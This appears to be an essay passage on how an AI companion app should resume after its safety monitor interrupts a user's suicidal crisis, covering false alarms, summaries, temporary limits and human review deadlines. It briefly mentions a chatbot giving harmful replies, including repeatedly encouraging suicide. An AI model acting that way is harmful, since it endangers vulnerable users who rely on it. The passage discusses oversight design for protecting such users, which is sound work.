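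None of these options has been tested with real users. The best evidence against resuming at once is indirect. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first seriously bad reply with a safer one, its later replies also improved. A companion that resumes with its harmful reply still in the conversation could therefore keep giving harmful replies. Erasing the whole evening would remove that reply, but then he would have to tell the companion about the crisis or pretend it hadn't happened.

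After a false alarm, the conversation should resume at once. If a novelist's AI companion disappeared in the middle of a chapter, he should get an apology and his chapter back. The monitor should also record why it was wrong, so that it doesn't interrupt the next chapter.

For the man with the dog, the second way seems best if the company has good reason to think it has corrected the fault. The summary should be short and in words he wouldn't mind his sister reading. It shouldn't include anything he told the counselor unless he chooses to add it, because that conversation was confidential. The companion shouldn't claim to know how that conversation went, but it can ask, and he can decline to answer.

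The new limits could last two weeks, during which the companion would ask about his safety once a day instead of in every reply and would challenge the idea that he is a burden. The monitor would read the companion's replies more closely and step in sooner. He should know about the limits and when they end, much as a crisis line tells callers when follow-up will stop. The companion could also offer to check in on Thursday evening, after the counselor's call, as long as it didn't present itself as a replacement for it.

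Waiting for a person to decide is justified when the company can't yet trust the companion, for example because it encouraged suicide repeatedly or because nobody knows why it failed. At Grow Therapy, the user's own therapist makes the decision. A reviewer such as Dana has never met the user and has only his messages, so she can't reliably judge whether he is well enough to have his companion back. She can better judge whether the companion is fit to talk to him, so she should decide that instead.

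She also needs a deadline. If she is still busy at noon, the man should get an explanation, a new time and the chance to talk to a person. Otherwise, the app has taken away his companion at a dangerous time and given him nothing in return. If the company decides never to restore the companion, it should tell him plainly. It could let him keep his chat history and choose whether a new model uses the old name, but the new model shouldn't pretend to be the companion he lost.
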